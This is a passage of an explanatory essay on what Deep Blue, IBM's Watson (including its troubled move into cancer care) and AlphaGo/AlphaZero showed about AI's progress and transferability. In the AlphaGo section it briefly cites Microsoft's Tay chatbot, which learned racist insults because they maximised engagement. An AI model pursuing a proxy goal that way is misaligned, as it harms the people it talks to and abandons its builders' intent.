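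If a critic would call a task mindless whether a narrow program or a generally intelligent one had mastered it, the criticism can't show which kind of program won, and no victory could prove the critic wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts in this way when the two appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dennett said Dreyfus had once been sure that no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered that in 1965 he had only reported that no computer could yet play even amateur chess, and that he had always called chess a formal game, which computers could master in principle. If that is right, Dreyfus had not changed his position.

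Shannon's dilemma suggests a fair test. Critics who narrow the concept of thinking should say what it still includes, and name a task that calls for it. Three of the critics did this to very different degrees:

| Critic | What Deep Blue lacked | Task that needs it, according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Emotional depth | Writing music or literature of artistic quality |
| Dreyfus | Everyday understanding | Understanding ordinary language |
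| Searle | Consciousness | None named |

Dreyfus gave the most exact answer, because Dennett pressed him for one. Dennett, who was working on a humanoid robot called Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked him for something that Cog would never be able to do. Dreyfus said that Cog would not understand natural language if its builders programmed it with symbolic rules, but that he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons should not be intelligent. His answer has held up, although people still argue over what counts as understanding. The systems that now handle language well are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on neurons.

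Hofstadter also risked a claim that later readers could check. He admitted his mistake about chess and said that music and literature, unlike chess, required a soul. He would think it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

Searle's criterion is different because, whatever a machine did, he could still ask whether it was conscious. This is a respectable position about consciousness, but it means no chess result could count for or against his view. He seems to have accepted this, since he told Hoekenga ten years later that Deep Blue was "of zero philosophical or psychological interest".

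Deep Blue's win mattered even if chess can be played well without human intelligence. The grandmaster Patrick Wolff, quoted by Hoekenga, said that machines could now do in other ways some things that had once required human intelligence. He added, "The intriguing question is, how many things are like that?" Saletan asked the same question about jobs. He noted that AT&T had used computers to eliminate 85% of its telephone operators' jobs, although the operators were more intelligent than the computers. After the match, some people consoled themselves that the mathematician John von Neumann had long ago classed chess as mere "computation", but he had put law and economics in the same class.

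### Forecasts made around the match

After Kasparov won in 1996, McDermott told his introductory AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best human players. Deep Blue proved him wrong within about fifteen months, and he said so at the start of his essay. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most of the computer-chess community also did not yet expect Deep Blue to win, and most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six. Krauthammer reported in Time that Kasparov himself had predicted that a machine would beat the best human in 2010, or perhaps never.

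These forecasts were closer than the headlines implied. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, so if the match had gone slightly differently, the experts might have looked right for another year or two. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected Kasparov to win easily, but wrote afterwards that the defeat was inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

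The roboticist Hans Moravec used Deep Blue to support a claim about how quickly machines in general would progress. In *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that chess machines had reached world-champion level with about 3% of the human brain's processing power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at only 3% efficiency, which would make the two sides about equal. He expected that as ordinary computers became more powerful, machines would begin to match people at more common skills "in coming decades". In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

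The chess match added little support to this estimate. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain, and 1% or 10% would have been about as plausible as 3%. But the forecast has done better than most others of the period. In the 2020s machines do hold conversations, translate and write code, although the strongest run in data centres rather than on cheap computers.

Sceptics described some of these abilities as distant. Van Gelder wrote that common sense "may well take centuries". His classic example was conversation, and he challenged readers to write a complete set of rules for just the second line of an ordinary one. Lake (1997), in a University of Alberta publication, wrote that computers were far behind at "reading and understanding this article". Less than thirty years later, language models answer small talk and summarise articles. Both writers were right that Deep Blue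 had none of these abilities, but Van Gelder was wrong about the timing. A win can be poor evidence that general AI is near without being evidence that it is far away.

McDermott's essay also said that "there are no big breakthroughs on the horizon," and he expected AI to progress through many small improvements. He said researchers had added neural networks to their toolkit as a technique that worked some of the time, although the press and some philosophers had hailed them as a revolution. He grouped them with game-tree search and hidden Markov models, a statistical method then common in speech recognition.

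McDermott's description was fair in 1997. It fits Deep Blue, since according to Schaeffer and Plaat the IBM researcher Gerry Tesauro used neural networks to help tune its scoring formula. But it was a poor guide to the future. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Deep Blue's co-creator Murray Campbell said that deep learning and neural networks had driven almost all of the attention and value in AI over the previous 10 to 15 years. By that reckoning, McDermott's description went out of date between about 2007 and 2012. He had allowed that breakthroughs might come, and "on the horizon" need not mean fifteen years ahead, so it is hard to call him plainly wrong. Still, a student who chose a research field based on his remarks would have underrated the technique that mattered most.

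### The lesson about learning

Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. In their part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata asked why Deep Blue had improved so much in a year. IBM's publicity emphasised computing power, but the machine's speed had only doubled. Searching one ply deeper multiplied the number of positions by four or five, so doubling the speed added less than half a ply. Deep Thought's builders had used a rule of thumb of 200 rating points for every sixfold increase in computing, by which a doubling would add a little under 80 points.

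Grandmasters, however, had noticed a change in the quality of Deep Blue's play. Simon and Munakata therefore credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge. They thought the most important part was perhaps the program's ability to adjust its scoring weights to the type of position, so that a bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

Simon and Munakata concluded that knowledge would gradually replace brute-force search as the main way to build strong systems. They thought people could not supply all of this knowledge by hand, especially if it needed constant updating, so programs would have to learn patterns for themselves. They wanted future systems to learn from published games and from their own analyses. Deep Blue's scoring formula had taken laborious work, since it considered up to 8,000 features and the team had programmed most of them by hand,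 according to Hoekenga.

Of the definite conclusions people drew from the match, this one has held up best. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, without a handmade scoring formula. Simon and Munakata were less accurate about speed, which is no less important now because training such systems takes enormous computing power. They reached their conclusion by asking what had made the machine stronger since 1996, which they could not have learned from the victory itself.

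Simon and Munakata's list of promising applications is harder to assess. It has seven general categories and seven fields, and includes scheduling, medical diagnosis, vehicles for hazardous environments and earthquake prediction. They expected these from "the whole range of available AI methods", and noted that work on many was already under way. The later success of a diagnostic program would therefore not be evidence about Deep Blue's methods.

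### Deep Blue's later uses

IBM's own conclusion was about hardware. Tan told Horgan that the project was part of a larger effort to learn how parallel processing could solve complex problems. A parallel computer divides a job among many processors working at the same time, which helps most when the parts of the job barely affect each other. David Stork, a pattern recognition specialist, gave Hoekenga the example of air flowing around a plane, where some processors can model the left wing while others model the nose. Processors can divide up lines of play in chess in much the same way. Stork did not expect Deep Blue's approach to help much with vision, which he considered far harder.

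After its win, Deep Blue was used by IBM for database research for four years and then retired, according to CIOL's *IBM Deep Blue shifted to museum*, a Reuters report from the time when one of its two towers went to the Smithsonian Institution. The transfer claim was therefore true of the machine, but only because IBM had built it for work such as searching databases. Deep Blue was a commercial IBM computer, the RS/6000 SP, to which the team had added chess software and chess chips that had no other obvious use. Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues report in *Thomas J. Watson Research Center, IBM Corp., Yorktown Heights, NY* that similar systems were already running at more than 2,800 sites.

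IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* repeats IBM's claim that Deep Blue inspired later supercomputers for finance, data mining and drug research. The claim is difficult to assess because IBM was already selling parallel computers for business use. To credit the chess project with the later machines, one would have to know what IBM learned from it that it would not have learned from working on ordinary customers' problems.

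Deep Blue's three main designers moved to financial modelling and data mining after the match. ChessBase's *After Deep Blue, IBM's Watson defeats Jeopardy champs* recounts that in 1999 IBM founded a Deep Computing Institute, which drew on the Deep Blue work to study problems such as credit card transactions, call centres and weather analysis. Hoekenga describes later IBM supercomputers as Deep Blue's distant offspring. One of them, Blue Gene/L at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, simulated nuclear explosions and the ageing of stockpiled weapons.

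A clearer case of useful software came from one of Deep Blue's rivals. Charles Leiserson's group at MIT built a chess program called Star Socrates, partly to test Cilk, a language that makes parallel computers easier to program. Chess was a demanding test because its lines of play branch irregularly and the program has to keep comparing them. Researchers later used Cilk for linear algebra and biological modelling. As Shannon had hoped, work on chess produced a tool for other problems, but the tool divided work among processors and had little to do with intelligence. Deep Blue's victory then made such projects harder to fund. Leiserson told Hoekenga that interest "goes to zero" after a success like that, and his chess team disbanded.

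Some people had expected the win to begin an era in which computers would take over jobs such as air traffic control. Almost fourteen years later, ChessBase reported that this era "has not quite materialized". Campbell explained that the Deep Blue team had not tried to deal with language, speech or vision because they did not know how.

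## Watson and the attempt to move a winning system into medicine

When IBM chose Jeopardy! as its next challenge, it wanted another Deep Blue, but also a machine whose skills its customers could use. *Building Watson* (2010), a set of slides by project leader David Ferrucci, stated both aims and listed health care among the possible markets. Watson is the clearest test of the transfer claim because IBM stated in advance what other work the technology might do and then sold it for that work, and hospitals kept records of what happened.

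### How Watson answered a clue

A Jeopardy! clue is a statement with something missing, and the first contestant to buzz in gets to supply it. A wrong answer loses as much money as a right one would have won, so contestants need to know how sure they are.

IBM already had a question-answering program, which a team of four had developed over six years. After a month of adaptation it got 13% of Jeopardy! clues right. As Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in an article also called *Building Watson*, the team then started again with a design called DeepQA, in which more than 100 imperfect techniques proposed and judged answers together. Given the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", Watson went through these steps:

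1. It parsed the clue and looked for a word giving the type of answer, in this case "country".
2. It searched its stored texts and databases, without using the internet, and collected several hundred candidate answers.
3. It ran quick checks that cut the list to about 100.
4. It searched again for passages containing both a candidate and the words of the clue.
5. More than 50 scoring programs rated this evidence. Some counted shared words, while others compared grammar, dates or locations, or rated the reliability of the source.
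6. A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers combined the scores, ranked the candidates and estimated how likely each was to be right.
7. Watson compared its confidence in the top answer with the state of the game and decided whether to buzz.

Bolivia had higher scores in simple searches because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile, but Argentina scored higher on geography, supporting passages and source reliability. If the search in the second step missed the right answer, no later step could recover it. The team aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.

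Watson's confidence estimates mattered as much as its answers. Suppose a program would get 40 of 100 clues right, but answers only the 50 it is most confident about. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, it gets all 40 and is right 80% of the time. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it is right only about 40% of the time, however many clues it skips. By 2010, when Watson attempted 70% of clues, it got about 85% of those right. Past winners had typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of those right. The comparison is approximate because the human figures include only clues on which the winner was also first to the buzzer.

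### Toronto and the buzzer

Watson's most famous mistake came on the final clue of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players answered Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks.

The question marks meant Watson's confidence was very low. On an ordinary clue it would probably not have answered, but every player has to answer the final one. It had bet only $947. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that analysed Watson's errors, nothing in the clue's wording pointed strongly and specifically to the right city. Watson also had no firm rule that the answer must be in the United States. Jeopardy! categories are often puns, and Ferrucci's team knew that some would mislead a computer, so Watson treated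 the category as just one more piece of evidence.

The scores therefore reflected how weak Watson's evidence was, but not the single fact that ruled Toronto out. A doctor can use a program that reports low confidence, but a patient's record may contain one fact, such as an allergy, that should rule out a treatment however much other evidence favours it.

Watson also had an advantage on the buzzer. Contestants must wait for a light that comes on after the host finishes reading the clue, and anyone who presses early is locked out for half a second. People try to anticipate the light, but Watson received an electronic signal and pressed a button mechanically, with almost no delay. Jennings and Rutter knew many of the same answers, so Watson's winning margin overstated its advantage in knowledge. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that one or two games, with their large bets,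 could not provide a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or that the host had to explain aloud.

### The conclusions of 2011

Ferrucci (2013) recalled that Watson won on 14 January 2011 and that the show aired a month later. The day after the final aired, an IBM advertisement described plans to apply Watson's skills to health care, finance and law. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that IBM was working with the speech-recognition company Nuance on a medical version that might be ready in 18 months.

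Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical* (2011) stated outright that diagnosis "isn't really that much different from answering a trivia question". It described a demonstration in which Watson received a patient's details one at a time. As blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut were added, Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis to Behçet's disease to Lyme disease, with a final confidence of 73%. The article acknowledged that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on the show, but in medicine would leave a one in five chance of being wrong.

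Some doctors predicted on their blogs that Watson would soon replace them. John Searle, who had been unimpressed by Deep Blue, objected that Watson did not understand the questions or know that it had won. He may well have been right, but his objection concerned whether Watson had general intelligence, and IBM's plans depended only on whether its abilities would transfer to medicine.

Ferrucci himself warned inside IBM that Watson had been designed for a trivia game and might fail a second-grade reading test. A year after the match, Martin Kohn, a doctor at IBM, listed the limits the quiz show had placed on the system in *Clinical Decision Support* (2012). Watson worked only in English and from a fixed collection of texts, and it needed past questions and answers to train on. Kohn expected further development to overcome these limits, but the need for training questions proved especially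 hard to meet.

In 2008 the team had already tried DeepQA outside Jeopardy!, on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, an American research competition. These were also factual questions, in a simpler form than Jeopardy! clues. DeepQA's accuracy was above 50% on Jeopardy! but only about 35% on the new questions. Accuracy on the new questions rose above 60% after the team spent a few weeks adding components made for the competition and retraining the system on its questions. The result supports a limited claim, that engineers could adapt the system to another set of factual questions if they had enough examples with known answers.

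### From medical trivia to patients

IBM's first medical training material also resembled the quiz show, since it came from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. One question asks for the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease. A textbook may well state the answer (the APC gene) in a single sentence, and Watson was good at finding facts stated that way.

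A question about a patient is different because no document is likely to describe that patient. *WatsonPaths* (2017), by Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, low haemoglobin and red blood cells of normal size. A doctor reasons that low haemoglobin means anaemia, that the cells' normal size narrows down the type, and that failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, a hormone needed to make red cells. The researchers' program works similarly. It breaks the case into separate findings, sends Watson a short question about each one, links the answers in a graph and calculates which conclusion the whole graph best supports.

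They tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions from practice material for medical exams, alongside a simple text search and a version of Watson adapted to medicine:

| System | All 500 questions | The 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored about 20%, so the adapted Watson had clearly learned something useful, but it still got more than half the questions wrong. Lally and colleagues found that it did well when one phrase in the question was strongly associated with the right diagnosis. It did worse than WatsonPaths when another detail ruled out an otherwise likely diagnosis, which resembles the Toronto mistake. Irrelevant details also hurt its performance, because it treated everything in a question as potentially important, an approach that suits concise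 quiz clues much better than medical records.

### What happened in the hospitals

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was one of IBM's first partners. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), its Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia, so that doctors could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported from a university audit that the hospital spent $62.1 million before abandoning the project. The title of Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson ‘choking on its own hype’ in healthcare* quotes the journalist David Freedman's judgement of what the breakup showed about IBM. The project had administrative problems as well as technical ones, as much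 of the money went to outside consultants and the auditors found that the project had bypassed purchasing rules.

The University of North Carolina had a better experience. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* repeats a newspaper report that Watson made the same recommendation as human experts in 99% of 1,000 cancer cases. That figure measures agreement with doctors and does not show whether patients did better.

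Studies of Watson for Oncology, IBM's main product for cancer doctors, produced many more figures of this kind. The system sorted treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Researchers compared its advice with what doctors had chosen, and the results varied widely. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence on novice and expert oncologists* collects several of them, including a study in India that found agreement on 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers. In Beijing, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) found agreement in 73.3% of 165 cases of advanced lung cancer, reported in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice*. A Danish hospital found agreement of only about 33% and decided not to buy the system.

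These percentages can overstate how closely Watson agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. It counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was among the treatments that Watson either recommended or listed as worth considering. A program also did not need to be capable of winning a quiz show to reach high agreement. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence for tumor diseases* lists a breast cancer program called MATE that agreed with specialists in 93.2% of cases.

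Agreement with Watson for Oncology is even harder to interpret because of how the system worked. A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. The system searched the medical literature only for studies that supported or explained its advice. A high rate of agreement therefore showed mainly that a hospital treated patients much as Sloan Kettering did. The Danish doctors thought the system relied too heavily on American studies.

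Ferrucci's Jeopardy! machine found answers in text, but in Watson for Oncology doctors supplied the answers. Eric Brown, Watson's research director, told IEEE Spectrum in *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* that Watson was a "collection of cognitive-computing technologies" which IBM combined differently for each product. On that description, the oncology product's failures are weaker evidence about the Jeopardy! machine than the shared name suggests. They are stronger evidence against the claim that a quiz victory was a good reason to expect a useful cancer adviser.

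IBM still spent more than $4 billion on buying health companies, including $2.6 billion for Truven, which had data on 100 million patients. In 2018, Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* reported that, according to documents obtained by STAT, the system had given unsafe and incorrect advice. In 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

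### Why medicine was harder than Jeopardy!

A quiz clue has one answer and contains what a player needs to find it, but a hospital record contains no question and may run to hundreds of pages, with abbreviations, copied passages and mistakes. Mike Barborak, a Watson engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that asking what is wrong with a patient, given the whole record, "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer". Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said that teaching a machine to read a record had been far harder than anyone expected. Even in the tidy prose of exam questions, the WatsonPaths software found only 65% of the relevant details and relationships, and 71% of what it picked out was correct.

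Jeopardy! also comes with an answer key, so the team could test each change to Watson on thousands of old clues and keep whatever improved the score. Nobody has such a key for many cancer patients. STAT's reporters watched Sloan Kettering doctors decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgery seldom cured such patients, and the doctors had little evidence about the alternatives. Recommended treatments were shown in green, and one doctor said, "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence." Even a well-supported answer could go out of date. Guidelines for treating lung cancer that had spread changed within a week of one conference presentation, and Watson's trainers could not update the system that fast.

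Watson could have avoided these disagreements by learning from what happened to patients. A program trained on which treatments had helped which kinds of patient would not need to copy anyone's preferences. But the doctors trained Watson on their choices of treatment, not on whether patients had survived. Chin thought a good system would need far more data than any one hospital had. Even among ten thousand patients with lung cancer, few will share the same type of tumour, medical history and treatment.

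Earlier medical programs had some of the same problems. Lally and colleagues describe a 1972 program that diagnosed abdominal pain about as well as experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where researchers developed it, but did not adapt well to other hospitals. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the same decade that recommended antibiotics, did better than most specialists in a test, but doctors never used it in practice, largely because entering a patient's details took more than half an hour. At a Florida hospital that used Watson for Oncology, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in data, and one week the system recommended a chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen.

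These explanations are hard to separate. Better language software would have helped with the records but would not have settled what to do about bladder cancer. Better data might have helped with that, but hospitals would still have had to connect the system to their own software and persuade doctors to use it.

### IBM's defence

IBM said in 2017 that the product was at an early stage and improving quickly, and that hospitals could adapt it to local treatments. In 2018, after the report of unsafe advice, the company said that the system covered 13 cancers and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. IBM also said it had released 11 software updates in the past year. These figures show that hospitals were using the system, but not that it helped.

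No independent study had tested whether it did. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, thought a clinical trial was unnecessary, saying that nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes. The comparison seems weak because jumping without a parachute is known to be deadly, while it was far from obvious that patients would do worse without Watson, particularly in a hospital full of cancer specialists.

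IBM's case for Watson was stronger where specialists were scarce. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time. The opinion of a leading New York hospital was probably much more useful to them than to specialists in Copenhagen. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 doctors could discuss only about one case in six, and doctors could get a quick opinion from Watson on the rest. In both places, Watson was useful mainly for distributing expert advice, a more modest achievement than IBM had advertised.

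### Was the aim wrong?

Large language models have since come much closer to doing what people hoped for in 2011, so the failure of Watson for Oncology did not show that computers can't help doctors make decisions. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of 39,849 patient visits in which a language model checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result. But the study tested the tool in working clinics with a comparison group, and Watson for Oncology had lacked such a test.

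This success does not support the transfer claim about Watson, because nobody adapted the Nairobi tool from a quiz-show machine. It also gives little support to the method claim, because language models do not work like DeepQA, which combined separate search and scoring programs. People who said in 2011 that computers would one day help with diagnosis were right, but Watson's victory gave them little reason to think that Watson's own technology would do it.

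Some of the difficulties persisted after Watson. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people written accounts of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong. Language models working alone from the full accounts identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Participants often left out important symptoms when they consulted the models. The models dated from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at eliciting missing details.

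## AlphaGo: a general method or a general system?

IBM sold hospitals a product under the Watson name, but hardly anyone proposed using AlphaGo itself in a hospital. DeepMind hoped to reuse the method it had used to build the program. AlphaGo is therefore the best test of the method claim, although observers sometimes switched from that claim to the transfer claim without noticing.

### Why Go needed a different kind of program

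Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, reports that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts the resulting game tree at roughly 10<sup>360</sup> positions, more than 10<sup>200</sup> times as many as in the tree for chess.

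Go's size was one obstacle, and another was that nobody had found a good formula for scoring Go positions, like the one Deep Blue's search depended on in chess. Nielsen (2016) explained in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that strong players judge positions largely by intuition and use vague phrases such as "good shape". From 2006 programmers partly got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick simulated games from it and counting the wins. These programs reached strong amateur level but stayed well below the professionals.

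### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. Silver and colleagues built the system in stages:

1. They trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. Each adjustment made the move that the human had played a little more probable. On new positions the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, while the best earlier program managed 44%.
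2. They copied this network and had the copy play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made the moves it had played more probable, and after a loss less probable. The improved copy beat the original in over 80% of games.
3. The improved copy then played another 30 million games against itself. The team took one position from each game and trained a value network to predict the winner from it.
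4. During a match, the tree search used the original policy network to suggest moves and the value network to judge the positions they led to.

The value network needed so many games because successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on only one position per game, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, so the network had generalised to new positions.

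The search decides which move to explore next by calculating a priority for each one:

priority = Q + 5 × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result so far of the lines that start with this move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, and T is the number of tries for all moves in that position. Suppose the search has made 100 tries, all of them on two moves:

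| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus for exploring | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The search tries B next because it has explored B much less than A, even though A has better results so far. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game, and uses this score to update Q for every move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

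Silver and colleagues also measured how well the program played with parts missing. On their scale, a player rated 230 points higher wins about 79% of games.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without the fast simulated games | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program | 1929 |
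| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |

AlphaGo's strength thus came from a combination of techniques, so anyone who says that "the method" works elsewhere needs to specify which of them they mean.

Parts of the system were specific to Go. Google's *AlphaGo* contrasted the program with expert systems "built with hand-crafted rules", which was mostly fair. But besides the board position, the networks' input included the number of empty points next to each group of stones and whether a move would win a ladder, a long series of forced moves that ends in a capture. The fast simulated games also used a few handmade rules of thumb. The extra inputs mattered less to the policy network than one might expect, since it still predicted 55.7% of human moves from the board and the move history alone.

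A more revealing limit was that the value network was trained only on games in which White received 7.5 extra points for moving second. To give weaker programs a head start, the team had to use non-standard handicap rules that kept those points.

### The matches and move 37

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five of their formal games. Fan won two of five faster informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count toward the result. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan said the program was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall".

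The following March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would have played it. The program's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000, an estimate that Dean traces to the policy network trained on human games. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and lost the game. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculates probabilities, but after seeing this move he decided that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

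The design explains how the program could choose a move to which its own policy network gave such a low probability. The network only guides the search. If the more obvious moves lead to poor positions, the search examines others and can select one that people hardly ever play. Move 37 was therefore good evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate the human games it learned from, but no evidence that it could find original solutions outside Go. Dean quotes with approval a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

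Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000, led to his only win. Gulf News' *Master of Go, but can it win elsewhere?* reports that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, tweeted during the game that AlphaGo mistakenly believed it was winning.

### What people expected of the method

Hassabis told reporters in January 2016 that the methods were general purpose and might one day help with problems "from medical diagnostics to climate modeling". He thought Google would first apply them to personal assistants, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected*. These were method claims. In NPR's *Forget Chess, A.I. Masters Wickedly Complex Chinese Game of Go* (2016), the hope was that the program itself "could quickly learn many other tasks", from recommending restaurants to reading medical images. This transfer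 claim is much less plausible, because AlphaGo's networks took a Go board as input and could only produce a Go move or a forecast of the winner.

*Where does AlphaGo go?* (2016), published on *Phys.org* in August, made the similarly strong claim that AlphaGo and programs like it had the architecture to handle complex problems "well beyond the game table".

Other researchers were more careful. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Francesca Rossi of IBM said AlphaGo's techniques "seem to be general enough" to apply outside games. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said only that they had produced "a very powerful system for Go". Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI expected the techniques to work on many other games.

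Nielsen made the broadest claim for the method. He thought AlphaGo mattered as part of a wider trend in which neural networks were learning to capture kinds of intuition that programmers could not write down. But he warned against reasoning that computers now had both logic and intuition and that general AI must therefore be close. The word "intuition" covers many mental activities, and success with some of them did not show that neural networks could manage the rest.

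The sceptics had two main objections. One was that games are unusually easy to learn from. In a Nature report quoted in Behind the Black's *What next for the computer Go program?*, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that a game can supply any amount of data and constant feedback on which moves were good. In medicine, he said, data may be scarce and it may be hard to tell whether a decision was good. He also said flatly that AlphaGo's technique was not broadly applicable.

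Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) collected related doubts. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said that all these successes came "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator can teach a robot arm basic physics but misses the details of touch that it needs to screw on a bottle cap. Pedro Domingos added that real goals are harder to state than winning. For example, Microsoft built a chatbot, Tay, to engage people on Twitter, and it learned to use racist insults, which were very effective at engaging them.

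The psychologist Gary Marcus raised the other objection, that people had built much of AlphaGo's ability into it. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* he noted that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had started without rules or tree search. He suspected that this program could not learn Go, which would mean that these additions helped AlphaGo learn it. He concluded that the same methods would probably master other two-player games with fixed rules, no chance and no hidden information, but would be less effective on problems less like these games.

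Before the match with Lee, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew a useful distinction between general approaches to building narrow systems and general approaches to building general systems. DeepMind's learning methods had worked on a fairly wide range of tasks with little adjustment, which was progress of the first kind. Brundage argued that this need not bring much progress towards general systems, which would have to apply what they learned on one task to another.

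### The successors in games

DeepMind removed one kind of built-in knowledge after another from its next programs. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. It started with random moves and played about five million games against itself, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

This worked because the search and the network improved each other. At each move, the search looked ahead and usually found something better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner, and the better network guided the next search. In AlphaZero, the version that also learned chess and shogi, training reduced this quantity:

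loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Nothing in this formula refers to Go. The game's actual result is z, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the share of the search spent on that move, and p is the probability the network gave it. The sum runs over all moves. A small extra term, omitted here, keeps the network's parameters from growing too large.

AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and drew the rest. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90 games and lost 8. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues noted that earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo search, as AlphaZero did, had been much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search, so AlphaZero's strength probably came from its neural network.

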